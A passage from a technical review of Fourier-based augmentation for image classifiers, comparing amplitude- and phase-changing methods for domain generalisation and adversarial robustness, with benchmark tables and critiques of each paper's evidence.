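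It would be slow to train many classifiers, so AGFA learns a probability distribution over the weights of the last layer. Each class j then has a score with a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j. For an image of class y, the loss is

max( 0, 1 + largest (μ_j + 1.96σ_j) among the wrong classes − (μ_y − 1.96σ_y) )

The loss compares a pessimistic score for the right class with an optimistic score for its closest rival. Suppose the means are 5 and 2. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the two scores are 4.02 and 2.98, and the loss is zero. If both are 1, the scores are 3.04 and 3.96, so some plausible classifiers would predict the wrong class, and the loss is 1.92.

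The generator turns 100 random numbers into an amplitude spectrum, which AGFA combines with the phase of a source image. The generator is trained to raise the loss and the classifier to lower it. To keep the images recognisable, AGFA blends the generated amplitude with the image's own, as in amplitude mix. The generator produces only half of the spectrum and mirrors it, so the resulting image is real-valued.

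AGFA had the highest accuracy on all five DomainBed datasets. These figures include SWAD, the weight-averaging method.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SWAD with amplitude mix | 88.1 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 51.2 | 46.4 | 66.8 |
| AGFA | 89.3 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 47.1 | 68.0 |

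AGFA beats random mixing by 0.7 to 1.3 points on every dataset, a more consistent gain than random mixing achieved over ordinary training. But it depends heavily on SWAD. Without it, AGFA's accuracy on PACS falls from 89.30 to 84.97, barely above random mixing without SWAD (84.7) and below FACT (86.4). SWAD averages weights, which probably steadies training while the two networks keep changing in response to each other.

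In the other ablations on PACS, accuracy without blending in the original amplitude is 87.25, below the 88.1 of SWAD alone. A version whose loss ignores the labels of the generated images scores 87.95, the same as a version that generates whole images instead of amplitudes. The whole-image version can't use labels because a generated image has no known class. Generating amplitudes is therefore no better than generating pixels with the same kind of loss, but it lets the image keep its label, which allows the better loss.

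The bound does not guarantee that AGFA will work on a real target domain. AGFA searches only among images with source phases, so it can't produce new shapes or camera angles. Kim and colleagues also mention later work suggesting that the bound can be loose, so the true error may be far below it.

### Frequency shortcuts

An augmentation can raise accuracy without making a network use better evidence. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) study frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a particular class. A network might identify zebras from a few frequencies in their stripes.

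To find a shortcut, the method removes one frequency at a time from the images of a class and measures how much the loss rises. It keeps the 5% of frequencies with the largest effect and filters the whole test set so that only these remain. The true positive rate is then the share of the class's images that the network still classifies correctly, and the false positive rate is the share of other images that it now assigns to the class. If both are high, those frequencies are enough to trigger the prediction whatever the picture shows.

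The tests used ResNet-18 and ten ImageNet classes. Each class's cells show the true positive rate, then the false positive rate. The last column shows accuracy on a new set of related classes in seven styles, such as cartoon, sculpture and toy. AutoAugment applies learned combinations of ordinary image operations, and SIN repaints training images in the style of various paintings.

| Training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat | Accuracy on new styles |
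|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80%, 12% | 54%, 19% | 80%, 4% | 36.7% |
| AutoAugment | 26%, 1% | 18%, 6% | 22%, 1% | 42.3% |
| AugMix | 16%, 1% | 88%, 24% | 34%, 3% | 39.6% |
| SIN | 6%, 0% | 6%, 6% | 98%, 55% | 48.7% |

AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. SIN removed both and created a strong one for Siamese cats, yet it had the highest accuracy on the new styles. Wang and colleagues warn that a shortcut can make a network appear to generalize when the new test images happen to contain it. Tabby cats were the related class for Siamese cats, and after filtering, the SIN network classified 93% of the tabbies and 74% of all other images as Siamese cats.

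The illusion explains only part of SIN's improvement, however. Tabby cats account for less than a fifth of its gain over standard training, and the network also improved on cows, dogs and fishing boats. The argument about zebras is weaker still. Horses were the related class, and the networks labelled almost none of them as zebras. Wang and colleagues treat this as a failure to learn the animal's shape, but a horse isn't a zebra, and stripes are a reasonable way to tell them apart.

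Changing the amplitude won't necessarily break a shortcut. The filter removes whole Fourier coefficients, so a shortcut may depend on phase as well as amplitude. Wang and colleagues found that some shortcuts are shapes. The same group's *DFM-X* (2023) targets shortcuts directly by using the maps of influential frequencies to make a network rely on a wider frequency range.

### Shifting and dropping amplitudes

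*Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces two augmentations to keep networks from learning shortcuts. Both are based on a theory in which simplified, linear convolutional networks learn fastest from the frequencies that dominate the average images of the classes. Changing the dominant frequencies throughout training should therefore make it harder for a network to rely on a few of them.

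Adversarial Amplitude Uncertainty Augmentation (AAUA) changes the low frequencies. In each colour channel it takes the mean μ and spread σ of the amplitudes inside a central window of random size. It also measures how much these two numbers vary between the images in a batch, as S_μ and S_σ. Inside the window it computes

new A = σ′ · (A − μ)/σ + μ′, where μ′ = μ + d₁ · S_μ and σ′ = σ + d₂ · S_σ

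AAUA uses the gradient to set d₁ and d₂ in five steps, each moving them by 1 in the direction that raises the loss. The mean can therefore shift by five times its usual variation between images. AAUA searches over only two numbers per channel, whereas SADA adjusts every frequency separately.

The published formula for AAUA can also change phase. If the search lowers the mean from 100 to 60 and keeps the spread at 80, a wave with an amplitude of 20 gets an amplitude of −20, which shifts its phase by 180 degrees. SADA sets negative amplitudes to zero, but AAUA's formula has no such step.

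Adversarial Amplitude Dropout (AAD) tends to remove the frequencies the network depends on most. It scales the gradients to between 0 and 1 and compares each with a random number in that range, so a frequency with a scaled gradient of 0.3 has a 30% chance of having its amplitude set to zero.

AAD can't be quite right as printed. Its scaling formula gives values between −1 and 0, which would never remove anything. The formula also uses the signed gradient, although the text refers to the gradient's magnitude. The sign matters because removing a wave with a positive gradient tends to lower the loss, which makes the image easier for the model.

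He and colleagues used both augmentations with a consistency loss and scored 81.39 on digits, 67.91 on PACS and 78.33 on CIFAR-10-C, ahead of SADA on all three. They list FACT at 59.10 on PACS, so random mixing did much worse than either guided method when there was only one source domain. FFM, a different frequency-based method, scored 70.4 on PACS in the same table. Most of the gain comes from AAUA, since removing it lowers the PACS score by 4.00 points, compared with 1.44 for AAD.

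To test for shortcuts, He and colleagues averaged Wang and colleagues' two rates over the ten classes. They did not include AutoAugment, so its row below was calculated the same way from Wang and colleagues' published figures.

| Training of ResNet-18 | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| AugMix | 24.2% | 4.6% |
| SIN | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| FACT | 27.4% | 4.8% |
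| AAUA | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| AAD | 28.0% | 8.3% |
| AAUA and AAD | 21.2% | 3.0% |
| AutoAugment | 7.2% | 1.1% |

The combination lowers both rates, but this is thin evidence that it reduces reliance on shortcuts, because the test has only 50 images per class and the table doesn't include the spread between runs. An average can also hide a strong shortcut for one class. AutoAugment, which was not designed to prevent shortcuts, did far better. This result contradicts He and colleagues' view that earlier augmentations only make the problem worse.

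The results also do not show that fewer shortcuts caused the higher accuracy. AAUA used alone raised the false positive rate by more than half, yet it accounted for most of the improvement on PACS. He et al. suggest that disturbing only the low frequencies pushes the network towards shortcuts in the high ones. They also acknowledge that nobody has examined how reliable this measure of shortcuts is.

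### Guided mixing with target images

*D-GAP* uses gradients to decide how much of a real donor's amplitude to mix in at each frequency. It is a domain adaptation method, so the donors can be unlabelled target images. It takes the size of the loss gradient for each amplitude, standardises these values to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and converts them to weights D between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve). Within a square window,

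new amplitude = (1 − D) · A + D · A′

A frequency with an average gradient gets half its amplitude from the donor. The donor's share rises to 73% at one standard deviation above the average and falls to 27% at one below, unless a preset limit applies. D-GAP therefore replaces the most amplitude where the network is most sensitive, but it isn't fully adversarial because it doesn't check that the donor's amplitude raises the loss.

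Because amplitude mixing can blur an image, D-GAP also averages the source and target images pixel by pixel and blends the result into the final image. This step also brings in the target image's phase.

The main tests used changes that occur in practice: wildlife cameras in new places (iWildCam), tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17), bird calls recorded with other microphones and in other habitats (BirdCalls), and galaxies seen through another telescope (Galaxy10). The scores are for the new domains. They are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, for iWildCam and BirdCalls, and accuracy for Camelyon17 and Galaxy10.

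| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Pixel mixing only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 68.2 |
| Guided amplitude mixing only | 35.6 | 95.7 | 37.6 | 77.9 |
| Fixed low-frequency map instead of gradients | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 | 80.5 |
| D-GAP | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

D-GAP beat the best general-purpose alternative on each dataset by 2.1 to 9.3 points. A fixed map that mixes low frequencies achieves 78% to 94% of D-GAP's improvement over no augmentation, and the gradients add only another 0.3 to 2.9 points.

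The case for using gradients also assumes that sensitive frequencies reflect the domain more than the class. Results on Galaxy10 support this, but the difference is small. Among the most sensitive 10% of frequencies, the overlap was 0.555 between different classes from the same telescope and 0.545 between the same class seen through different telescopes.

D-GAP also averaged 89.03 on PACS, against 87.88 for FACT, but FACT doesn't use target images. (The paper reports using ResNet-18 for PACS, but its baseline of 84.08 is the figure that Xu and colleagues gave for ResNet-50.) The extra gradient calculation slows training. A step took 90 milliseconds, compared with 63 for FACT and 24 for ordinary training, although D-GAP needed less than half FACT's memory.

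Robust Domain Adaptation (RDA; Huang, Guan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier adaptation method, also uses target images in its attack. It divides the spectrum into 192 bands, trains a small network to choose up to 10% of them, and mixes in the same bands from a target image to raise the loss. A second loss favours bands that are not essential to the image. The method mixes whole coefficients, so it changes phase as well as amplitude.

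On GTA5 to Cityscapes, attacking only the loss on the labelled source images raised the baseline from 36.6 to 45.2 mIoU. FDA's plain swap reached 44.64 with the same kind of network, so borrowing the target's appearance alone could account for much of this gain. Adding the full attack to the complete FDA system raised its score from 50.5 to 52.8.

### Resistance to small attacks on pixels

The methods so far make adversarial changes to amplitude to prepare a network for new domains. Two others use amplitude to defend against small adversarial changes to pixels, usually limited to 8/255, as in APR's CIFAR-10 test.

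In *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, Tan, Kawamoto and Kera first attack an image with either the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step, or projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller ones. They then combine the attacked image's amplitude with the clean image's phase and train on the result alongside the clean image. The amplitude comes from an attack on the whole image, so it isn't the worst possible amplitude for that phase.

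PGD made a standard ResNet-18 misclassify 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images. The error was 37.8% when only the amplitude came from the attacked images, and 76.4% when only the phase did. The attack therefore did most of its harm through the phase, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that convolutional networks depend mainly on amplitude.

The table shows a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 after training with ten-step PGD. The last column averages the paper's results over the five severities.

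| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 94.1 | 0.2 | 85.4 |
| APR-SP | 94.3 | 0.3 | 89.1 |
| Clean and attacked | 83.8 | 46.2 | 81.7 |
| Clean and attacked amplitude | 88.5 | 42.6 | 85.2 |
| Clean and attacked phase | 86.2 | 39.6 | 83.6 |

Training on attacked amplitudes scored 3.6 points lower under attack than ordinary adversarial training, but 4.7 points higher on clean images and 3.5 points higher on corrupted ones. On corrupted images, it beat clean training only at the two highest severities in these results and was slightly worse on average, although Tan and colleagues say it improves on clean training there.

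The benefit was clearer when training used FGSM, which can cause catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist that one attack but stays vulnerable to others. After ordinary FGSM training, a ResNet-18 was 87.4% accurate under FGSM but only 3.4% under PGD. After training with attacked amplitudes, it was 78.5% accurate under FGSM and 30.6% under PGD, and its accuracy on corrupted images was two points higher than after clean training.

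These PGD results may overstate the defence's robustness. The stated step size is 0.1, about three times the maximum permitted change of 8/255. Steps that large make the attack's search ineffective, unless 0.1 is a fraction of that limit. The main results don't include AutoAttack, the stronger standard test. The Fourier transforms add negligible computation compared with ten-step PGD, which requires ten extra forward and backward passes per image.

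Li, Li and colleagues (2024) do use AutoAttack in their paper on Dual Adversarial Training (DAT). DAT trains a generator to produce amplitudes that raise the loss, much as AGFA does, but its generator also receives the network's output for the image. DAT mixes the generated amplitude with the original in random proportions, then attacks the pixels of both the original and the recombined image. The network learns from both images and their attacked versions, and a consistency loss keeps its predictions for the original and recombined images close.

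The permitted change was 8 out of 255, in steps of 2. Each figure below is a ResNet-18's average over seven runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack, no amplitude change | 82.87 | 49.52 | 58.27 | 24.92 |
| Random donors | 83.41 | 49.81 | 62.19 | 25.82 |
| Generated amplitude without mixing | 81.45 | 50.13 | 59.84 | 25.41 |
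| DAT | 84.17 | 51.36 | 62.57 | 27.11 |

This is the clearest comparison between random and adversarial amplitudes, because the rest of the training stays the same. Against AutoAttack, random donors add 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100, and the generator adds another 1.6 and 1.3. On clean CIFAR-100 images, random donors provide almost all of the gain.

DAT also improved on earlier defences without the usual loss of clean accuracy. The best earlier defence in the ResNet-18 comparison scored 50.51 under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 25.82 on CIFAR-100. DAT's lead on CIFAR-10 is three points under 20-step PGD but less than one point under AutoAttack, so results under PGD, the weaker attack, make the benefit look larger than it is. APR-SP scored much lower under AutoAttack, at 45.7, but it started from a weaker form of adversarial training.

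Li and colleagues offer a proof that training on changed amplitudes drives the weights on amplitude features to zero. Like Xu and colleagues' argument for FACT, the proof assumes that a network's features divide cleanly into those from amplitude and those from phase. Their own ablation is evidence against the proof's conclusion. Replacing the original amplitude entirely, instead of mixing it with the generated one, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.2 points under AutoAttack and 2.7 points on clean images, and they conclude that the network still needs some of the original amplitude.

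To limit computation, DAT takes only five attack steps per image and uses a loss that makes each step more effective. Taking five steps on each of two images requires about as much computation as the common ten-step attack on one. Training on four versions of every image and updating the generator require further computation.

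## Augmentations that also change phase

Most of the methods described so far preserve an image's phase, and their developers credit the gains to that. If they are right, changing the phase as well should remove much of the benefit. But several augmentations that change phase improve robustness about as much as those that preserve it. This better fits another explanation, that networks become robust by training on many different disturbances of the spectrum, whether or not these change the phase. Most of the comparisons have flaws, however.

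### Adding random waves

Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), by Vaish and colleagues, adds one random plane wave to each colour channel:

new channel = channel + σ · wave(f, ω), clipped to the allowed range

AFA draws the frequency f and direction ω uniformly and the strength σ from an exponential distribution, so strong waves are rare. The squared pixel values of each wave add up to 1 before it is scaled by σ. At σ = 10, a typical pixel of a 224 by 224 image therefore changes by about 11 brightness levels out of 255.

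In their proof, Vaish and colleagues describe adding a wave to an image as a change of amplitude at the wave's frequency. Adding a wave usually changes the phase too, especially where the image's own wave at that frequency is weak.

The network trains on ordinary images and wave images together, but normalises them separately. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its mean and spread over the current batch. Wave images have unusual means and spreads, which would distort the normalisation of the ordinary ones. AFA therefore gives each of these layers a second, auxiliary set of statistics and scaling parameters for the wave images. The two kinds of image share all other weights, and the network uses only the main set at test time. The loss is a plain average:

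loss = ½ · (classification loss on ordinary images + classification loss on wave images)

With a ResNet-50, AFA lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 68.0 and raised clean accuracy from 75.6% to 76.5%. APR-SP had an mCE of 72.7 in the same tests, and adding AFA lowered it to 66.7. AFA also raised accuracy on the artworks and other renditions in ImageNet-R from 36.2% to 38.1%, whereas APR-SP lowered it.

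The ablation, on a ResNet-18, shows how much depends on the training set-up:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.67 | 48.30 | 84.7 | 68.9 |
| AFA without the separate path | 83.25 | 58.70 | 84.4 | 66.7 |
| Full AFA | 88.22 | 62.53 | 81.0 | 68.2 |

Without the separate path, the waves give two thirds to three quarters of the improvement on the CIFAR datasets, but less than a tenth of it on ImageNet. This version also drops the second loss term and the ordinary images, so the ablation does not show which of the three matters. Training on both kinds of image with shared normalisation would have been a better control.

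CCT, a transformer, has no batch normalisation and so needs no second path. Training it on both kinds of image still lowered its mCE from 70.7 to 61.0, so keeping ordinary images in the training may matter more than normalising them separately.

The choice of disturbance may matter less than the training set-up. Vaish and colleagues compared AFA with AugMax, which uses the same kind of second path but searches for the most harmful combination of ordinary image operations. With the same consistency loss and AugMix on the main path, a ResNet-18 scored 80.4 mCE with AFA's random waves and 80.6 with AugMax, compared with 87.1 for AugMix alone.

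Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, had earlier added plane waves to AugMix's list of operations. Like AFA, their method changes both amplitude and phase at the wave's frequency. When a few random waves were the only operation, a Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 27.0% to 18.1%. APR-P, which replaces every amplitude and preserves every phase, had lowered the same type of network's error by a similar amount, from 26.9% to 18.3%. However, Soklaski and colleagues used a consistency loss in all their versions, while APR-P used none.

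Adding waves to AugMix's usual operations reduced the error from 10.9% to 9.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 36.3% to 34.8% on CIFAR-100-C. Error fell much more on test images with plane waves added. At a strength of 2, the average CIFAR-10 error fell from 28% to 9%, and the error for the most harmful wave from 83% to 15%. Learning to tolerate a disturbance at any single frequency evidently helps only a little with common corruptions, most of which disturb many frequencies at once.

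The same may be true of medical scans. Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, added AFA to nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system. On scans with 14 kinds of artificial damage, the average Dice score rose from 80.1 to 85.0 for hearts and from 73.0 to 76.0 for prostates. One kind, spike noise, closely resembles AFA because it is a stray value in the Fourier data that an MRI scanner records. On undamaged scans from other datasets, the gains were only 0.4 and 1.3 points, and MixUp did better on both.

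### Disturbing weak waves more than strong ones

Lee and colleagues designed Vital Phase Augmentation (VIPAug) because common corruptions change phase as well as amplitude. Their method divides the spectrum into blocks of 2 by 2 frequencies and calls the phase of the strongest wave in each block vital. It changes the other three phases more, in two ways:

- VIPAug-G adds Gaussian noise to all phases. On CIFAR-10, its standard deviation is 0.001 radians for vital phases and 0.014 for the rest.
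- VIPAug-F sometimes replaces the non-vital phases with those of a fractal image, though it spares some of them at low frequencies on certain datasets.

VIPAug combines both with the amplitudes from APR-SP, so APR-SP is the right baseline. The networks in this table are ResNet-18s, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error | ImageNet-100-C mCE |
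|---|---|---|---|
| APR-SP | 8.7 | 31.5 | 65.4 |
| VIPAug-G | 8.4 | 31.2 | 63.4 |
| VIPAug-F | 8.6 | 31.3 | 64.5 |
| VIPAug | 8.4 | 31.2 | 63.2 |

On the full ImageNet-C, VIPAug lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 67.4 to 65.8 and raised clean accuracy from 75.6% to 75.9%. Results improved by 4 to 6 points on the three kinds of noise, by 4 on snow and frost, and by at most 1 on glass blur, zoom blur and elastic distortion, which displace edges and so alter phase.

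The phase noise in VIPAug-G probably does not cause its gains. Phase shifts of 0.014 radians (0.8 degrees) change a typical pixel by less than one brightness level in an image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 60.

The type of Fourier transform is a more likely cause of VIPAug's gain. VIPAug treats the colour channels as a third dimension of the image, while APR transforms each channel separately. When Lee and colleagues transformed each channel separately in VIPAug, its error on CIFAR-100-C rose by 2.3 points, leaving it about two points worse than APR-SP. They did not test APR-SP with the three-dimensional transform, so the transform could account for the entire gain.

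Another comparison suggests how much results vary between training runs. Lee and colleagues applied the same noise to vital and non-vital phases and raised it from 0.001 to 0.005 radians, still less than a third of a degree. The ImageNet-100-C mCE rose from 64.9 to 66.1. Such a small phase shift can hardly have caused that increase, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues got their clearest result by reversing the method, so that it disturbs the strongest wave in each block and protects a weaker one. This raised the mCE from 63.2 to 68.2, which is worse than APR-SP without any phase noise. They conclude that the phases of strong waves are more robust features. But replacing the phase of a strong wave also changes the pixels more, so the mCE may have risen only because the reversed version damaged the images more.

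Phases can also come from other training images. Xu and Tian (2023), in *Semantic-Aware Mixup for Domain Generalization*, blend the phases of two images, along with their labels, if the images share a class or a domain. Their method averaged 88.55 on PACS with a ResNet-50, compared with 87.88 for FACT. Leaving out phase blending for any one of these kinds of pair lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.5 points, and adding it for pairs that differed in both class and domain lowered the score by 0.8.

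These differences are close to the variation between runs. The blending also mishandles phase wraparound. Phases of 170 and −170 degrees are only 20 degrees apart, but their plain average is 0 degrees, which turns the wave almost upside down.

### Searching for harmful phases

PhaseAT, by Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseAT*, is the opposite of the adversarial amplitude methods, since it keeps the amplitude and searches for phases that raise the loss. It separates an image's brightness from its colour and transforms only the brightness channel. Starting from a phase change δ of zero at every frequency, it takes five steps of the form

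new δ = δ + 0.2 · W · sign(G), limited to between −ε and ε

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the phase. W is the size of that gradient, rescaled to run from 0 at the least influential frequency to 1 at the most influential. The method adds δ to the phases, transforms back and restores the colours. The network then trains on the original and altered images with equal weight.

Five steps of 0.2 can shift a phase by at most 1 radian, or 57 degrees, and most phases move much less because of W. Shifting a strong wave changes the image more than shifting a weak one by the same amount, so strong waves tend to have the largest gradients. PhaseAT therefore mainly changes the kind of phases that VIPAug protects.

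Sharshar and colleagues tested it on tissue slides from five medical centres (Camelyon17) and on four collections of retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. They trained a DenseNet-121 from scratch on all but one centre or collection, then measured its accuracy on the one left out. The table shows the average accuracy after each had been left out once.

| Training | Tissue slides | Retinal photographs |
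|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9 | 51.8 |
| AdverIN, adversarial brightness curves | 80.5 | 54.6 |
| ConDiSR, separation of style from content | 81.7 | 55.4 |
| RAS4DG, random amplitude spectra | 81.6 | 56.8 |
| PhaseAT | 85.7 | 58.1 |

PhaseAT beat the amplitude method, RAS4DG, by 4.1 points on tissue images and 1.3 on retinal images. Its largest gain over ordinary training was with data from only one medical centre, where accuracy rose from 52.1% to 74.3%. But RAS4DG reached 72.1% there, so random amplitudes accounted for 20 of the 22 points.

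Each of the five centres was used in turn as the only source. For four of them, PhaseAT beat RAS4DG by 2.21 to 2.26 points, which is oddly constant given that results vary by a point or more between runs. For the fifth, AdverIN was slightly ahead of PhaseAT.

Pretraining removed most of PhaseAT's benefit. Adding PhaseAT to a DenseNet pretrained on ImageNet raised its average accuracy on the tissue slides from 90.7% to 91.7%, but lowered its accuracy on one centre from 92.6% to 86.9%.

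The ablation on tissue slides compares changes to phase and amplitude within the same adversarial method:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.9 |
| Adversarial amplitude, phase fixed | 77.9 |
| Adversarial phase and amplitude | 78.5 |
| Random phase changes within the same limit | 81.9 |
| Adversarial phase without W | 56.5 |
| PhaseAT | 85.7 |

Random phase changes achieved half of PhaseAT's gain and matched the best competing methods, so a network can benefit from augmentation that leaves amplitude unchanged. This is strong evidence that the gains do not require intact phase.

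Without W, every phase can move by the full step, and accuracy fell 21 points below ordinary training, so this does not show that phase is unimportant. The useful phase changes are probably small enough to leave the relevant structure visible, just as people can overlook moderate phase shifts in some scenes. Tissue images may also tolerate phase changes unusually well, because slightly displaced cells can still show the same disease, while a giraffe with a scrambled outline is hard to recognise.

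The ablation also does not compare amplitude and phase fairly. Sharshar and colleagues do not state how far the amplitudes could change, and a limit in radians has no direct equivalent for amplitude. The amplitude version scored the same as ordinary training, which could be because its changes were too small to matter. RAS4DG gained almost four points by changing amplitudes in a different way.

### Comparing equal disturbances

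Preserving phase is not enough for a large gain, since phase-only copies did worse than all the other amplitude changes that Xu and colleagues tried. The remaining question is whether disturbing amplitude is better than disturbing phase by the same amount.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization via Frequency-domain-based Feature Disentanglement and Interaction*, came closest to testing this. They multiplied each value in the phase spectrum, the amplitude spectrum or both by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, added some weaker noise, and trained a ResNet-18 on PACS. The last column is for FFDI, their own design, which separates low- and high-frequency features.

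| Disturbed spectrum | Ordinary network | FFDI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79.7 | 83.1 |
| Phase | 81.7 | 84.6 |
| Amplitude | 82.6 | 85.5 |
| Both | 83.2 | 86.3 |

Phase noise improved results about two thirds as much as amplitude noise, and disturbing both phase and amplitude worked best. The type of disturbance still matters, since similar noise applied directly to the pixels of the ordinary network's training images gave only 80.8. Mixing amplitudes between images, as FACT does, gave 83.0.

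However, the same formula affects the two spectra differently. On average, it changes amplitudes by 25% and, if the phases are evenly spread, shifts phases by 22.5 degrees. This phase shift changes the pixels about three times as much as the amplitude change does, measured by squared differences and excluding overall brightness. Amplitude noise can also raise or lower the overall brightness by up to half, which phase noise can't. Either difference could explain why amplitude noise did better.

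FourierMix, from *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), also perturbs the amplitude and phase spectra separately, but the main tests don't include a version that changes only one. These tests measure the certified radius, the size of pixel change that provably cannot alter a prediction. On CIFAR-10-C, the average radius was 0.388 with FourierMix and 0.385 with AugMix. Adding a consistency loss raised these to 0.460 and 0.437, so the loss increased the radius far more than the choice of augmentation did.

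A matched experiment would move each Fourier coefficient by the same distance in every version. Changing the amplitude moves a coefficient towards or away from zero, while changing the phase moves it around a circle. A 40% amplitude change and a 23-degree phase shift move it equally far and so change the pixels equally. The experiment would leave the zero-frequency coefficient unchanged and use the same network, loss and number of altered copies throughout.

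If preserving phase causes the gains, the amplitude version should do better, and its lead should grow with the size of the change. If varied disturbance is enough to produce the gains, the two versions should score about the same. The experiment would also need to measure how well people recognise the altered images, because the same amount of pixel change may obscure an object's shape more in one version than in the other. Nobody appears to have published such a test.
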